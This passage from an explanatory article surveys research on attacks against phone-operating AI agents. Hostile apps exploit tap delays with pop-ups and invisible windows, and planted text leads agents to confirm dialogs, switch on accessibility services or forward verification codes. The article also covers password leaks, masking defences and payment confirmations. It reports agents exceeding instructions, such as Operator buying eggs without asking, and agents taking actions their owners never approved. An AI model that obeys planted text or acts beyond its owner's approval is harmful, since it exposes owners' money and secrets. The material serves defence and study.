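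Some target apps showed a confirmation dialog before actions such as deleting files. When the dialog had nothing to do with their task, the agents refused to confirm in 59 of 60 trials. When the hostile app had first given them a plausible reason to expect the dialog, they confirmed in 34 of 60. Only AutoGLM went from 0% to 100%, though the paper's introduction gives those figures for the agents as a whole. The other five agents confirmed in three to eight of their ten trials.

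Qian and colleagues also found that if the hostile app only opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often completed the remaining steps to switch on an accessibility service for it. This could let an app with hardly any permissions control the phone without the agent. They give no success rate for this attack.

The attack works only if the owner sends the agent into the hostile app and the attacker knows roughly how slow the agent is and where the target button will be. Multi-step attacks also need a target app that keeps its place while in the background, and the researchers picked apps that do. The reported success rates measure what a prepared attacker can achieve, not how often this would happen to someone using an agent.

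### Pop-ups and invisible windows

Hostile apps can also interrupt an agent with a pop-up. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on emulated phones, mostly with Mobile-Agent-v2, a framework that controls the phone from a computer. In 75 of the 110 cases, a deceptive window or fake text-message alert appeared while the agent was working. Another 24 tested whether the agent would refuse harmful requests from its own user, and 11 tested how it handled sensitive information already on the phone.

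Excluding cases where it simply failed at its task, the agent did at least part of the harmful action in 16.4% of cases with GPT-5 and 56.3% with UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a small model trained to operate screens. Most of the other models were between 40% and 55%. These rates cover all three kinds of case, so they don't isolate the effect of pop-ups, but attacks succeeded most often in the cases with pop-ups. The test setup also made the attack somewhat easier, because a computer signalled when the agent reached a chosen point, such as opening a particular app, and a helper app then drew the pop-up. A real hostile app would have to work out the right moment itself.

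Having the agent review its own actions lowered the rate from 54.9% to 48.8% for GPT-4o and from 41.7% to 34.6% for a preview version of GPT-5. Turning on extra reasoning made no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 55.1% to 60%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5's much lower rate suggests that better models can learn to treat pop-ups as untrustworthy.

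A better model helps less if the pop-up appears after the model has made its decision. In *From Assistants to Adversaries*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine agents for eleven weaknesses, including this one. They also placed invisible windows over buttons to catch the agent's taps. Five of the agents were frameworks run from a computer, and the other four were commercial products that the researchers didn't name. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten.

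| Agent | How it presses buttons | Invisible window | Pop-up just before the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five frameworks | ADB, in two cases also an accessibility service | 10 | 10 |
| Agent A | System-level input or an accessibility service | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | System-level input or an accessibility service | 0 | 10 |
| Agent C | Accessibility service | 10 | 10 |
| Agent D | Accessibility service | 10 | 0 |

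In these results, Agent A resisted both attacks and Agents B and D each resisted one, although the paper's introduction says that every agent failed against both. Each agent had between four and eight of the eleven weaknesses.

Two of the eleven don't involve a hostile app. In those, the researchers put harmful or garbled text into the user's own request. In another test, they replaced real apps with forgeries of the same name, which an ordinary app can't do by itself. A simpler attack added an app with a copied name and icon to the home screen. It worked against three of the frameworks in all ten trials because those frameworks open apps by locating the icon.

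### Looking again before tapping

An agent can guard against the timing attack by checking the screen again just before it taps. Wu and colleagues added this check to Mobile-Agent-v2 and made the agent match its planned action more strictly to the items on the screen. The success rate of attacks using invisible windows and late pop-ups fell from ten in ten to zero. Because they made several changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the extra check helped.

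Better evidence comes from desktop computers. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average delay of 6.5 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its click. Just before the click, Xu's defence checks whether the screen or the list of open windows has changed. It caught all 180 attacks that used pop-ups or swapped windows, with no false alarms, and took less than a tenth of a second. But it missed almost every attack in which a web page changed without looking any different.

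Phone agents could do something similar, although moving advertisements and incoming messages might cause more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues recommend a simpler check, confirming that the expected app is still in front. This would catch the switch from the notes app to the shopping app, but not a button that changes within the same app. Neither check helps if a false message has already misled the agent.

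### Is a phone with a hostile app already lost?

A sceptic could object that all of these attacks assume a hostile app on the phone, and that such a phone is compromised with or without an agent. This is largely true of the false login page and the reading of typed text through an accessibility service, because an app with those rights can already do much of what a banking trojan does.

A hostile app can use an agent to do things that the app has no permission to do itself. The app in *Mind the Gap*, for example, couldn't have sent a text message by itself, but it could get an agent to send one. Android isolates apps so that someone can install a notes app without trusting its developer with their messages and money. An agent that taps without checking which app is in front removes that protection.

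Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that careful owners can reduce the risk by installing few apps and using only well-vetted stores. It is unclear how reliably a store would catch an app like this, since its code does little more than display a screen and open other apps. None of the 67 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, flagged it, but this is limited evidence because scanners are best at recognising malware they already know. One of the other tools that Qian and colleagues tried did flag the app's ability to open the messaging app as suspicious.

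A hostile app can also choose when to act. Zhu and colleagues found that software can usually tell an agent's taps from a person's. Qian and colleagues point out that a hostile app could use this to stay harmless until an agent is in control. An owner who tries the app by hand would then see nothing unusual.

### What carries over to built-in agents

Zhang and colleagues didn't test agents built into the phone's system, and several of their attacks probably wouldn't work on those agents. Altering saved screenshots, listening in on text sent to the keyboard and reaching the controlling computer all depend on how the frameworks exchange data with the phone. A built-in agent can capture the screen and type without using those channels.

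Faint text is more likely to carry over, because it only has to appear in the image the AI model receives. ByteDance's Doubao also works by looking at the screen. None of these studies tested whether it follows text its owner can't see, but the Tsinghua trials showed that counterfeit and hostile apps could mislead it.

Any agent that waits for a model to decide has a delay before it taps, however it sends the tap. Whether a hostile app can exploit the delay depends on the checks the maker has added. Commercial agents A and B, which Wu and colleagues tested, can both inject taps at system level, but pop-ups that appeared during the delay succeeded against B every time and never against A. Phone makers are well placed to fix this because they control the software that delivers the taps and could have it cancel any tap whose target app has changed.

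Agents A, B and C also ignored misleading text on the screen in every trial. Wu and colleagues think this may be because these agents rely more on fixed rules and less on the model's reasoning. If so, the result may not hold for newer built-in agents that let a model choose each step.

The commercial agents also had several weaknesses that none of the frameworks showed. One of these exposed details of the user's request. To save time, the agents opened pages inside other apps through special links, which can contain those details. Another app can register to receive these links, and the agents didn't check which app received them. In the tests, all four agents passed links to a hostile app, which received food searches from one kind and route details, such as home and work addresses, from another. The frameworks that Wu and colleagues could test this way avoided the leak because they opened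 apps by tapping through the screen.

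## Can passwords and one-time codes be kept from the agent?

Android and masking software can hide some passwords and one-time codes from an agent, but no method tested so far hides all of them. Hiding them helps less once an app is logged in, because a hijacked agent can misuse the open account without a password. Passkeys and fingerprint checks give the agent no password or code to copy, though the owner may still approve the wrong request.

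### How one agent gets past two checks

A one-time code proves that whoever is logging in has the owner's phone or can at least read the messages sent to it. Thieves often get passwords without going near the phone, for example through a fake website or a leak at another company. The code stops them because they would have to steal it separately.

An agent with accessibility-level control can reach both passwords and one-time codes. It can type the password, open the message containing the code and type that in too. Entering the correct code still shows that the right phone is involved, but no longer shows that its owner is using it.

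As a made-up example of how much protection this removes, suppose a thief has a 1% chance of getting the password and an independent 1% chance of getting the code. The chance of getting both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance, or one in 200, that someone hijacks the owner's agent and gets both at once. That is 50 times as likely as both separate thefts succeeding, even though the hijack is only half as likely as either one.

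Passwords and one-time codes weren't fully independent checks even before agents, since many people do their banking on the phone that receives their codes. *The Postman* (2025), a security study of the Italian postal service's digital identity system, calls the phone a bottleneck when a login uses several channels that aren't truly independent. Malware that controls a phone could already exploit this. An agent gives the same opportunity to attackers who can't get malware onto the phone but can send its owner a message.

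### Where a secret can leak

A secret can leak before the agent opens any app. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an owner who includes a payment password in the request. The agent then keeps the password until it reaches a screen where it must be entered. The table lists this and the other places where someone could read a password or code.

| Place | Who could read the secret there |
|---|---|
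| The owner's request | The agent and the company running its AI model |
| The screen | The agent and any other software allowed to capture the screen |
| Notifications | The agent, if the notification appears on the screen; apps with notification access, unless Android hides the code |
| The accessibility tree | Any accessibility service the owner has turned on, unless the app restricts the field |
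| Typed text | The app that receives it; accessibility services; with some ADB frameworks, any installed app |
| The agent's memory and logs | Anyone who can open the files; anyone who hijacks the agent later |
| Screenshots on the maker's servers | The company and anyone who breaks into its servers |

One-time codes are less exposed to the leak of typed text from ADB frameworks than the success rates suggest. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, the agent typed a calendar entry with an account number and a name in non-Latin characters, not a password. Two of the three leaky frameworks use the unprotected channel only for non-Latin characters, so a six-digit code would leak this way only from Open-AutoGLM. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an accessibility service can receive the plain text of password fields, but they tested that leak with the same calendar entry.

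Some agents also keep what they have seen. AppAgent and AppAgentX save screenshots so they can replay tasks. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anonymization-Enhanced Privacy Protection for Mobile GUI Agents* that AppCopilot automatically stores details about its user for future tasks. Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *PriMobiBench* that AI services may also keep data for up to 30 days by default in logs used to detect abuse, and some stored conversations for longer.

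An old log is more dangerous if it contains passwords than if it contains only one-time codes. A code usually expires within minutes, so a thief has to read it almost immediately, while a password works until the owner changes it.

### What agents have disclosed in tests

The most direct example is the Tsinghua trial in which ByteDance's Doubao forwarded a message containing a verification code. ByteDance promises that users complete identity checks themselves, but this only stops Doubao from entering codes, not from forwarding them to others.

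Jin and colleagues measured how often attacks using planted text and fake dialogs succeeded. In 27 of their 83 cases, the attacker wanted the agent to disclose information. With up to 15 tries per case, the attacks succeeded in 85% to 89% of these 27 cases, depending on the agent. For planted text, a program checked whether the information had reached the attacker, for instance by email. For fake dialogs, the researchers counted a success as soon as the agent tapped the button to accept, which shows that the agent agreed to something harmful but not that any data left the phone.

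Across all the attackers' goals, tasks that used several apps (89% to 92%) were easier to attack than tasks in one app (76% to 82%). Jin and colleagues suggest that switching between apps may make agents worse at judging what they read. That would be a problem for logins, since the agent often has to fetch a one-time code from one app and enter it in another.

A model's general caution may not do much to protect passwords and codes. An agent that refuses a plainly dangerous request might still paste a one-time code into a chat. In MobileWorldSafety, Chen and colleagues found that attacks aimed at disclosing sensitive information had consistently high success rates against most of the six agents. Attacks that put someone in physical danger or spread harmful content generally succeeded less often. Chen and colleagues think disclosure gets past the models' safety training because it doesn't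 destroy anything.

Agents also disclose too much when nobody is attacking them, as in the form-filling study *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026). No model in the study was best at all three measured abilities: finishing tasks, finishing them without needless disclosure, and using saved preferences later. An owner therefore can't assume that the most capable agent is also the most discreet.

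Even if the agent discloses nothing, the company that receives its screenshots can learn a lot from them. Cen and colleagues combined 50 invented user profiles with tasks in 16 apps and placed 2,960 private details in the screenshots. The best of five models, GPT-5-mini, recognised 74.7% of the details and correctly inferred up to 71.2% of the profile information. It did better on explicit financial details, such as payment cards, at 82% to 88%. The study tested what a curious company could find out, so it doesn't show that companies do this.

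*Mind the Third Eye! Benchmarking Privacy Awareness in MLLM-powered Smartphone Agents* (2025) argues that an agent asked to paste a password into a login field should recognise the request as sensitive and alert the user first. The user can then stop the agent, but the warning comes too late if the agent has already seen the password.

### Replacing secrets with placeholders

An agent usually needs to copy a code rather than understand it, so software can give the AI model a stand-in. Zhao and colleagues built a system that does this:

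1. Software under the owner's control looks for private details in the owner's request, the text of the screen and the screenshot.
2. It replaces each detail with a placeholder, which consists of a label such as "phone number" and five characters. It keeps the real values in a local table.
3. The AI model in the cloud plans with the placeholders and may ask the agent to type one into a field.
4. The local software puts the real value back just before typing.

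If the task involves comparing hidden values, such as two dates, a small local model does it and returns only the answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on PrivScreen, a collection of more than 500 app screenshots with made-up personal details. Masking cut GPT-5's leakage rate from 97.1% to 18.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions about the screens fell only from 93% to 90%. The accuracy of a smaller model, UI-TARS-7B, fell from 80% to 61%. On AndroidLab, a set of 138 phone tasks, Gemini 3 Flash working from screenshots completed 63.8% of the tasks with masking, down from 70.3% without it. A leakage rate of 18.8% may be acceptable for street names, but it would be far too high for bank passwords.

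Some leaks happen because the screen splits a value into pieces or shortens it. In *PrivacyGuard*, Yuan and Li (2026) join the pieces before masking them. In a test with fragmented and abbreviated English addresses, their system masked the complete address 90% of the time, compared with 34% for the system by Zhao and colleagues. In sessions of five screens, it leaked 34% to 83% less, depending on the language and on the AI model used to recover the details. Yuan and Li also ran it on a 2022 Xiaomi phone, so masking doesn't need a separate computer.

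Neither result shows how well masking would protect passwords. Yuan and Li's software covers names, addresses and contact details, as well as numbers and codes that the surrounding text marks as private. A message that introduces a number as a verification code might provide enough context for the software to recognise it. A password can be any string of characters, including an ordinary word, so it is harder to recognise without a label.

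The placeholders can also reveal information about the values they hide. Zhao and colleagues compute the five characters at the end of each placeholder from the real value, using a published formula with no secret key. A company that received a placeholder could run all one million six-digit codes through the formula and look for a match. The five characters have up to 60 million possible combinations, so a match would usually be the right code. Yuan and Li avoid this problem by numbering their placeholders, although the placeholders may still reveal how long a hidden number is.

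Masking protects secrets better from a company that might look at them than from someone who hijacks the agent. If planted text gets the AI model to send an attacker the placeholder for a bank code in a chat, the local software replaces the placeholder with the real code, as it would in any other message, and the attacker receives it. Yuan and Li leave it to the agent to check where a value is going. Shen and colleagues likewise exclude prompt injection from the threats their masking prototype addresses.

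A safer system would tie each secret to the app or site it is meant for, so that the local software would enter a bank's code only in that bank's app. Password managers already do something similar by offering a saved password only on the site it belongs to.

Another approach is to send the cloud less of the screen. *CORE* uses a model on the phone to pick out the relevant parts, which reduces what the cloud receives by up to 55.6% but means slightly fewer tasks are completed. Cen and colleagues masked private details that the task didn't need, which cut successful profiling by up to 58% and lowered task performance by about 8%. Both methods can hide an unrelated bank notification while the agent books a restaurant, but neither hides a code that the agent has to use. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports that agents completed more tasks when they could see the private details they needed, but still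 fewer than when the whole screen was visible.

### What Android hides, and from which agents

Android's protections work best against agents that owners install and least well against agents that the phone's maker builds in. Google designed them mainly to stop malware. MITRE's *Access Notifications*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, lists several malware families that read notifications and suggests that developers keep sensitive data out of notifications.

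Android Authority's *Here's how Android 15 protects your two-factor authentication codes from malicious apps* reports that, since Android 15, the system has prevented most apps from seeing one-time codes in notifications, even apps with permission to read all notifications. Some trusted apps are exempt through a permission described in OmniROM's *Restrict sensitive notifications from untrusted listeners*, a copy of a change to Android's source code. Android Authority found that Android gives this permission only to apps that have a particular system role or are signed by the phone's maker. A maker could therefore exempt its own agent, but an agent that the owner installs would normally not qualify.

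Whether an app can read sensitive notifications can depend on the phone's maker. Android Authority's *Android 15 is preventing Windows Phone Link from showing certain notifications* (2024) reports that Microsoft's Phone Link, which displays a phone's notifications on a computer, lost access to sensitive notifications on most phones but apparently kept it on Samsung phones with recent software.

This protection also has gaps for agents that owners install. It applies to apps that receive notifications through Android's notification service, but an agent that reads the screen can still see the code in a banner or open the message. Kosmala (2025), in *Sensitive notification content hidden from AutoResponder since Android 15 (fixable)*, adds that Android's detection of sensitive notifications isn't fully reliable and that owners can get around the restriction. Kosmala's company makes an automatic-reply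 app, so it has an interest in access to notifications.

Android 16 also hides codes on the lock screen, but only in high-risk situations, according to Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen* (2025). This does little to stop an agent from reading codes on an unlocked phone.

Apps can mark a whole window as secure, which blocks screenshots of it, including those an agent requests over ADB. Positive Technologies warns that not all developers use this option. The mark doesn't remove text from the accessibility tree, so an agent that reads the tree may still get a code that is missing from the screenshot. With an agent like Doubao, which has permission to capture secure content, the protection also depends partly on the phone's maker continuing to honour the mark.

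App developers can restrict individual fields in the accessibility tree so that, according to Android Developers, only services declared as accessibility tools can read or operate them. This blocks a general-purpose agent but not a blind customer's screen reader. Google Play rejects apps that falsely declare themselves accessibility tools, and Google's malware scanner blocks them on phones. Android Developers recommends the setting for login pages, payments and screens with personal or financial data.

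The property behind this defence has existed since Android 14, according to Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property*, though Google presents the defence as part of Android 16. Android 16 adds automatic protection for screens where developers had already turned on a defence against deceptive overlays. Other apps still have to opt in. The restriction applies only to accessibility services, so it doesn't affect an agent that captures the screen and injects taps with system permissions. To keep a password field out of screenshots, the developer also has to mark the window as secure.

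### Logins that leave nothing to copy

The owner never sees or types a code when using passkeys or fingerprint approval, so these methods don't depend on hiding one from the agent. The table compares them with the two common kinds of one-time code.

| Method | What an agent could copy | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | The code | Enter it, or send it to someone else |
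| Code from an authenticator app | The code, unless the app hides it or stays locked | Enter it, or send it to someone else |
| Passkey | Nothing that works for another login | Start a login and wait for the owner to unlock the passkey |
| Fingerprint approval | Nothing that works for another approval | Prepare a login or payment and wait for the owner's finger |

An authenticator app calculates a new code on the phone, typically every 30 seconds. The code never travels over the phone network, which helps protect it from thieves who persuade a phone company to transfer the owner's number to their own SIM card. The app offers much less protection against an agent that can open it and read the code.

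A passkey is a cryptographic key held by the phone or a password manager. The website sends a random challenge, the phone or password manager signs it with the key, and the website checks the signature. The signature is valid only for that website and that login, so copying it is useless. Before signing, the phone normally asks for the owner's fingerprint, face or screen-lock PIN. The PIN is the weakest of these here because, like a password, it is a secret that the agent might see or the owner might reveal to it.

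Fingerprint approval works similarly from the owner's side. Software that injects taps can operate the touchscreen but not the fingerprint sensor. The check has to require the sensor, though, because if a bank's app only asks the customer to tap "Approve", the agent can tap that button.

Someone who reads a password can use it from another device, perhaps weeks later, while someone who can only trigger an approval has to work through the agent and gets only what the owner approves. A single approval can still be serious, since it may give access to an account for weeks or register a new phone with the bank. A passkey can't ensure that owners notice when an agent has prepared the wrong login or payment, which depends on the confirmation steps.

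Official guidance already discourages relying on text messages for login codes. *The Postman* cites earlier work saying that both the US standards institute NIST and a payment-card standard deprecate text-message codes when the user logs in on the phone that receives them. NIST's guidelines, revised in 2025, are less absolute and class codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", which means a service may use them but has to explain the risks and offer an alternative.

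Replacing text messages with an authenticator app on the same phone would address much of that concern but wouldn't solve the problem with agents. The owner can separate the two factors again by receiving codes on a second phone or using a hardware key that requires a physical touch. The agent can then type the password but can't complete a new login alone. This is less convenient, and it doesn't protect accounts already open on the first phone.

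## Do confirmations prevent wrong payments and messages?

Confirmations can stop many wrong payments and messages, but only if the agent recognises that an action needs approval, shows its owner the right details, and asks rarely enough that the owner still reads the requests.

### Mistakes, overstepping and hijacking

Suppose an owner asks the agent to pay Ana back €40 for dinner. The agent may misread the task and send €400, or pay a different contact called Ana. It may go beyond the task and also send Ben money because the chat shows that he paid for the taxi. Or someone may hijack the agent with a planted message that gives a false account number for Ana.

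An owner who reads the confirmation will probably notice the €400 and will certainly wonder why the agent wants to pay Ben. The false account number is much harder to catch, because few people know their friends' account numbers and the attacker has made everything else look right.

All these cases look much the same to the bank, because the customer's usual phone is sending money from an account that is already logged in. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference discussed this problem in November 2026. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

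Agents often make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 124 phone tasks, such as changing settings, sending emails and creating calendar events. The paper's own agent, which operates apps over ADB and can also use commands and other tools, completed 75.0% of the tasks. The three agents it was compared with completed 37.1% to 62.1%. Most of these failures wouldn't cost the owner money, since an agent that gets stuck at a login page, for example, hasn't made a payment.

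In some runs, the agent called a tool but didn't check that the intended change had happened on the phone. This is more worrying for payments, because the agent may pay twice if it wrongly treats a payment as failed, or leave a bill unpaid if it wrongly treats the payment as successful. Doubao made the second kind of mistake with a text message.

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser rather than a phone, to find cheap eggs that could be delivered. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery charges, without asking first. OpenAI had designed it to ask before making purchases and acknowledged that the safeguard had failed.

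### Why money and words are hard to take back

Once a bank transfer arrives, the sender's bank usually can't retrieve it without help from the recipient or the recipient's bank. Instant transfers arrive within seconds, so the recipient may have spent or moved the money before the phone's owner notices. Card purchases are easier to undo, because the shop may cancel the order and the owner can dispute some charges.

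Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number before a customer sends a transfer. This check would often catch the false account number for Ana, but not the €400 or the payment to the wrong Ana. It also helps only if the owner sees the warning, which an agent filling in the payment form may tap past.

Messages have no equivalent of a refund. Many apps let the sender delete a message, but the recipient may already have read, copied or acted on it. A message can also commit the phone's owner to something, such as taking a job or cancelling a lease, and withdrawing may be awkward even when the law allows it.

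Checking a payment or message before it is sent is much more useful than logging it afterwards. A short delay can also help. If an agent holds each message for a minute, its owner can cancel it, but only if they are watching.

### What US banks reported in October 2026

The reports of AI agents inside Americans' bank accounts mostly go back to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 22 October. Unnamed sources told Mills that major banks had detected unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to be acting independently of their users' instructions. Customers had generally given the agents permission and a login, which most banks' rules forbid. Mills repeated this to CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, saying that many cases simply involved customers handing over a username or password.

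Mills doesn't say how many accounts were involved or whether these agents ran on phones, in browsers or on companies' servers, and he mentions no customer who lost money. Some of the agents contacted call centres, which doesn't require a banking app. The article is good evidence that banks are struggling with agents that have customers' logins, but only indirect evidence about agents that operate a phone.

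The banks' statements were more limited. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Mills's sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. These accounts can both be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution. Faridi (2026) reported in *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had already said on 13 October that the bank wouldn't let just any outside agent into customers' accounts.

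Citi doesn't allow outside agents to log in or make transactions (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Its customers can still give certain providers read-only access, which lets software see a balance but not spend it. Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access while it worked out who is liable for payments they authorise, and that a human should approve money leaving an account.

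Like the Chinese apps that block Doubao, these banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The banks' security concerns may still be valid, but requiring a human to approve each transfer would also slow down agents that move customers' money to get better rates.

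Later in October, Bank of America emailed customers to warn them against giving their username or password to outside services, including AI agents. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes the email's warning to those who do so anyway: "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access". A spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that the email was genuine.

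Bank of America says on an undated page, *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing*, that a service with a customer's login has the same access as the customer, who usually can't limit what it sees. The service also stores the login, so a breach there could expose it. The bank recommends its own data-sharing system, in which customers log in at the bank and choose what to share. If a service already has the login, the bank says the safest way to cut off access is to change the password.

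This advice only partly fits a phone agent, which can use an account that is already open. Changing the password may end that session, but the agent regains access as soon as the owner logs in again on the same phone. To prevent this, the owner has to turn off the agent or keep it out of the app.

### How a confirmation step works

A confirmation step interrupts the agent's loop between the decision and the tap:

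1. The AI model proposes an action, such as tapping "Pay".
2. The model or a fixed rule decides whether the action needs approval.
3. The agent stops and shows the owner what it is about to do.
4. The owner approves, refuses or takes over.
5. If the owner approves, the agent performs the action.

The second step can rely on the model's judgement or on a rule in ordinary program code. The model may recognise an unusual risk that no programmer thought of, but it can also miss an obvious one. A rule is more predictable. It could require approval whenever the agent is in a payment app or about to press a button labelled "Pay". But that rule would miss a button labelled "Buy again", and a rule broad enough to catch every such button would interrupt the owner constantly. The bank or shop can also require its own check, which doesn't depend on the agent recognising the risk.

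Confirmations also differ in what they show the owner. A confirmation may show a sentence written by the model, such as "Send €40 to Ana?", or the amount and account number that ordinary code copied from the payment form. In a hand-over, which ByteDance promises for payments, the owner sees the real payment page and presses the button. This gives the owner the best view of the payment but saves them less work.

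Whatever the confirmation shows the owner, it must require approval the agent can't give itself, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a dialog that ignores injected taps.

### When the agent doesn't ask

A confirmation step can't help if nothing triggers it, as Fowler found with the eggs. Li and colleagues included 30 exploratory safety tasks in their benchmark to test whether an agent recognises when it needs approval. Each task was labelled as one the agent could carry out directly, one that required a warning and the user's confirmation, or one the agent had to refuse or leave to the user. The benchmark is designed to check what the agent did, including whether it acted before getting approval or changed something after saying it had refused.

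The researchers tested four pairs of models, in which one model plans and the other operates the screen. The pairs refused dangerous actions 80.0% to 90.0% of the time, so even the best pair failed to refuse one in ten. If all 30 tasks counted towards these rates, the worst pair refused 24 and the best 27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These figures are limited evidence about confirmations because they count refusals. The paper doesn't report separately how often the agents asked at the right time or how often they asked unnecessarily. An agent that refused everything would score 100% and be useless. Both pairings led by HY3-preview reached 90.0% but completed only 56.5% and 57.3% of ordinary tasks, while pairings led by DeepSeek V4 flash completed 68.7% and 74.8%. Li and colleagues describe the safety tasks as an early test of the method, not a certification.

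Messages are harder to classify than payments. "See you at eight" is harmless in most chats, but it can cause trouble in a chat with someone the owner is avoiding. Requiring approval for every message would catch this, but reading each one could take the owner about as much effort as sending it.

### When the summary is wrong

The agent's confirmation request isn't an independent check, because the model that makes an error also writes the request. If the agent has confused two contacts called Ana, the request will probably contain the same mistake, and "Send €40 to Ana?" looks correct to an owner who has only one Ana in mind.

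Confirmations are less reliable when the agent has been hijacked, because the attacker may influence the confirmation summary as well as the payment. The owner might read "Pay restaurant deposit, €40" while the payment form contains the attacker's account number.

If ordinary code copies the details from the form, the model is not involved in this step. For many online payments, EU rules already go further by requiring the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee. The approval is valid only for those details, so it no longer works if software changes either one afterwards. An owner who reads the bank's screen would see the €400 even if the agent's summary gave a different amount. A payment to the wrong Ana might still get through, because the bank would show a real name that the owner half expects.

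For messages, the obvious solution is for the confirmation to show the full text and the recipient's photo and number instead of a summary. This works well for a short reply but less well for a long email with an attachment, which the owner may approve after reading only the first line.

### When the owner approves by habit

Confirmations become less effective when nearly all the requests are correct. Suppose an agent takes 20 important actions a month, such as sending payments and important messages, and gets 0.5% of them wrong. If it asks about each one, the owner will see one wrong request in every 200, or about one every ten months. By then, the owner has approved about 199 correct requests and learned not to bother reading them.

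Asking for confirmation of harmless actions too can make the owner even more careless about approving requests, because a smaller share of them contain mistakes. If the agent asks about nine harmless actions for every consequential one, only one request in 2,000 will contain a costly mistake.

Almost everyone in the web-page study described earlier accepted a planted privacy policy. A payment request is much shorter, so owners are probably more likely to notice a wrong one. It is unclear how much more likely, which matters to anyone who relies on confirmations.

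Makers can let an agent pay regular bills up to a limit without asking, but require approval for a new payee or an unusual amount. This would catch both the €400 and the attacker's account number while leaving most payments uninterrupted. It would miss a wrong payment that looks routine, such as paying the same electricity bill twice.

### When the screen changes after approval

The screen can also change while the owner is deciding. A hostile app can already exploit the short delay between an agent's screenshot and its tap, and waiting for a busy owner to answer may add several minutes. In that time, a price may rise, a delivery slot may disappear or a new message may move the button. If the agent then taps the position it chose earlier, it may do something the owner never approved.

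To prevent a wrong payment, the agent has to read the payee and amount again after approval and stop if either has changed. Binding the approval to a specific payment, as EU rules require, has the same effect even if the agent doesn't check. Messaging apps usually have no such protection, so the agent has to check that it is still in the right chat.

An app's own confirmation dialog protects the owner only if the owner answers it, but the agent may accept it itself, as agents often did in the timing attacks described earlier.

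### How small error rates add up

At an error rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 20 actions a month has about a 70% chance of sending at least one wrong payment or message in a year. This assumes that errors are independent, so the chance of getting all 240 actions right is 0.995²⁴⁰, or about 30%.

A check that catches nine in ten errors lowers the error rate to 0.05% and the chance of at least one error in a year to about 11%. The table shows how much these figures depend on the quality of the check.

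| Share of errors the check catches | Error rate that remains | Chance of at least one error in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | about 70% |
| Half | 0.25% | about 45% |
| Nine in ten | 0.05% | about 11% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.005% | about 1% |

These rates are illustrative and don't describe any real agent. Catching nine in ten errors is also hard, because the agent has to ask before acting and the owner has to notice the mistake. If the agent asks about 90% of its wrong actions and the owner spots 80% of those, the check catches 72% of all wrong actions (0.9 × 0.8). The chance that at least one gets through in a year is then about 29%.

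Real errors may not be independent either. An agent that has saved the wrong number for Ana will make the same mistake every time it writes to her. For a given error rate, this makes a year without errors more likely, but increases the average number of errors in the years that have them.

Owners and banks can reasonably react differently to the same numbers. An owner may accept an 11% chance of one mistake a year, especially if most mistakes are small. A bank with a million such customers could expect about 120,000 wrong payments and messages a year, and would have to handle the complaints about the payments.

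### Who bears the loss

The hardest legal cases are those in which the owner authorised the agent but not the payment. The US, the EU and China wrote their rules mainly with thieves and human helpers in mind. The table summarises the rules for ordinary consumer payments from a bank account or, in China, through an electronic payment service.

| Where | Usual rule for an unauthorised payment | What can shift the loss to the customer |
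|---|---|---|
| US | The bank bears most of the loss; the customer's share is up to $50 or $500 if they report a stolen card or login in time | The customer gave someone access, and that person went beyond what the customer allowed |
| EU | The bank refunds the payment; the customer's share is at most €50 | The customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
| China | The payment provider bears the loss | The provider proves that the customer was at fault |

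The US exception is the most direct threat to someone who uses an agent. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a customer who gives a relative or co-worker a bank card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person spends too much. The customer stays liable until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. If courts treat an agent the same way, its owner would have to cover payments it makes by mistake or beyond its permission.

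The law may treat a hijacked agent's payments differently, because Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud. But an attacker who hijacks the agent by planting text on a web page never holds the owner's login, so a court would have to decide whether tricking the agent counts as obtaining access. It would also have to decide whether an owner who leaves a banking app open to an agent has handed over access. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect such transactions to test existing consumer protection law and possibly lead to lawsuits.

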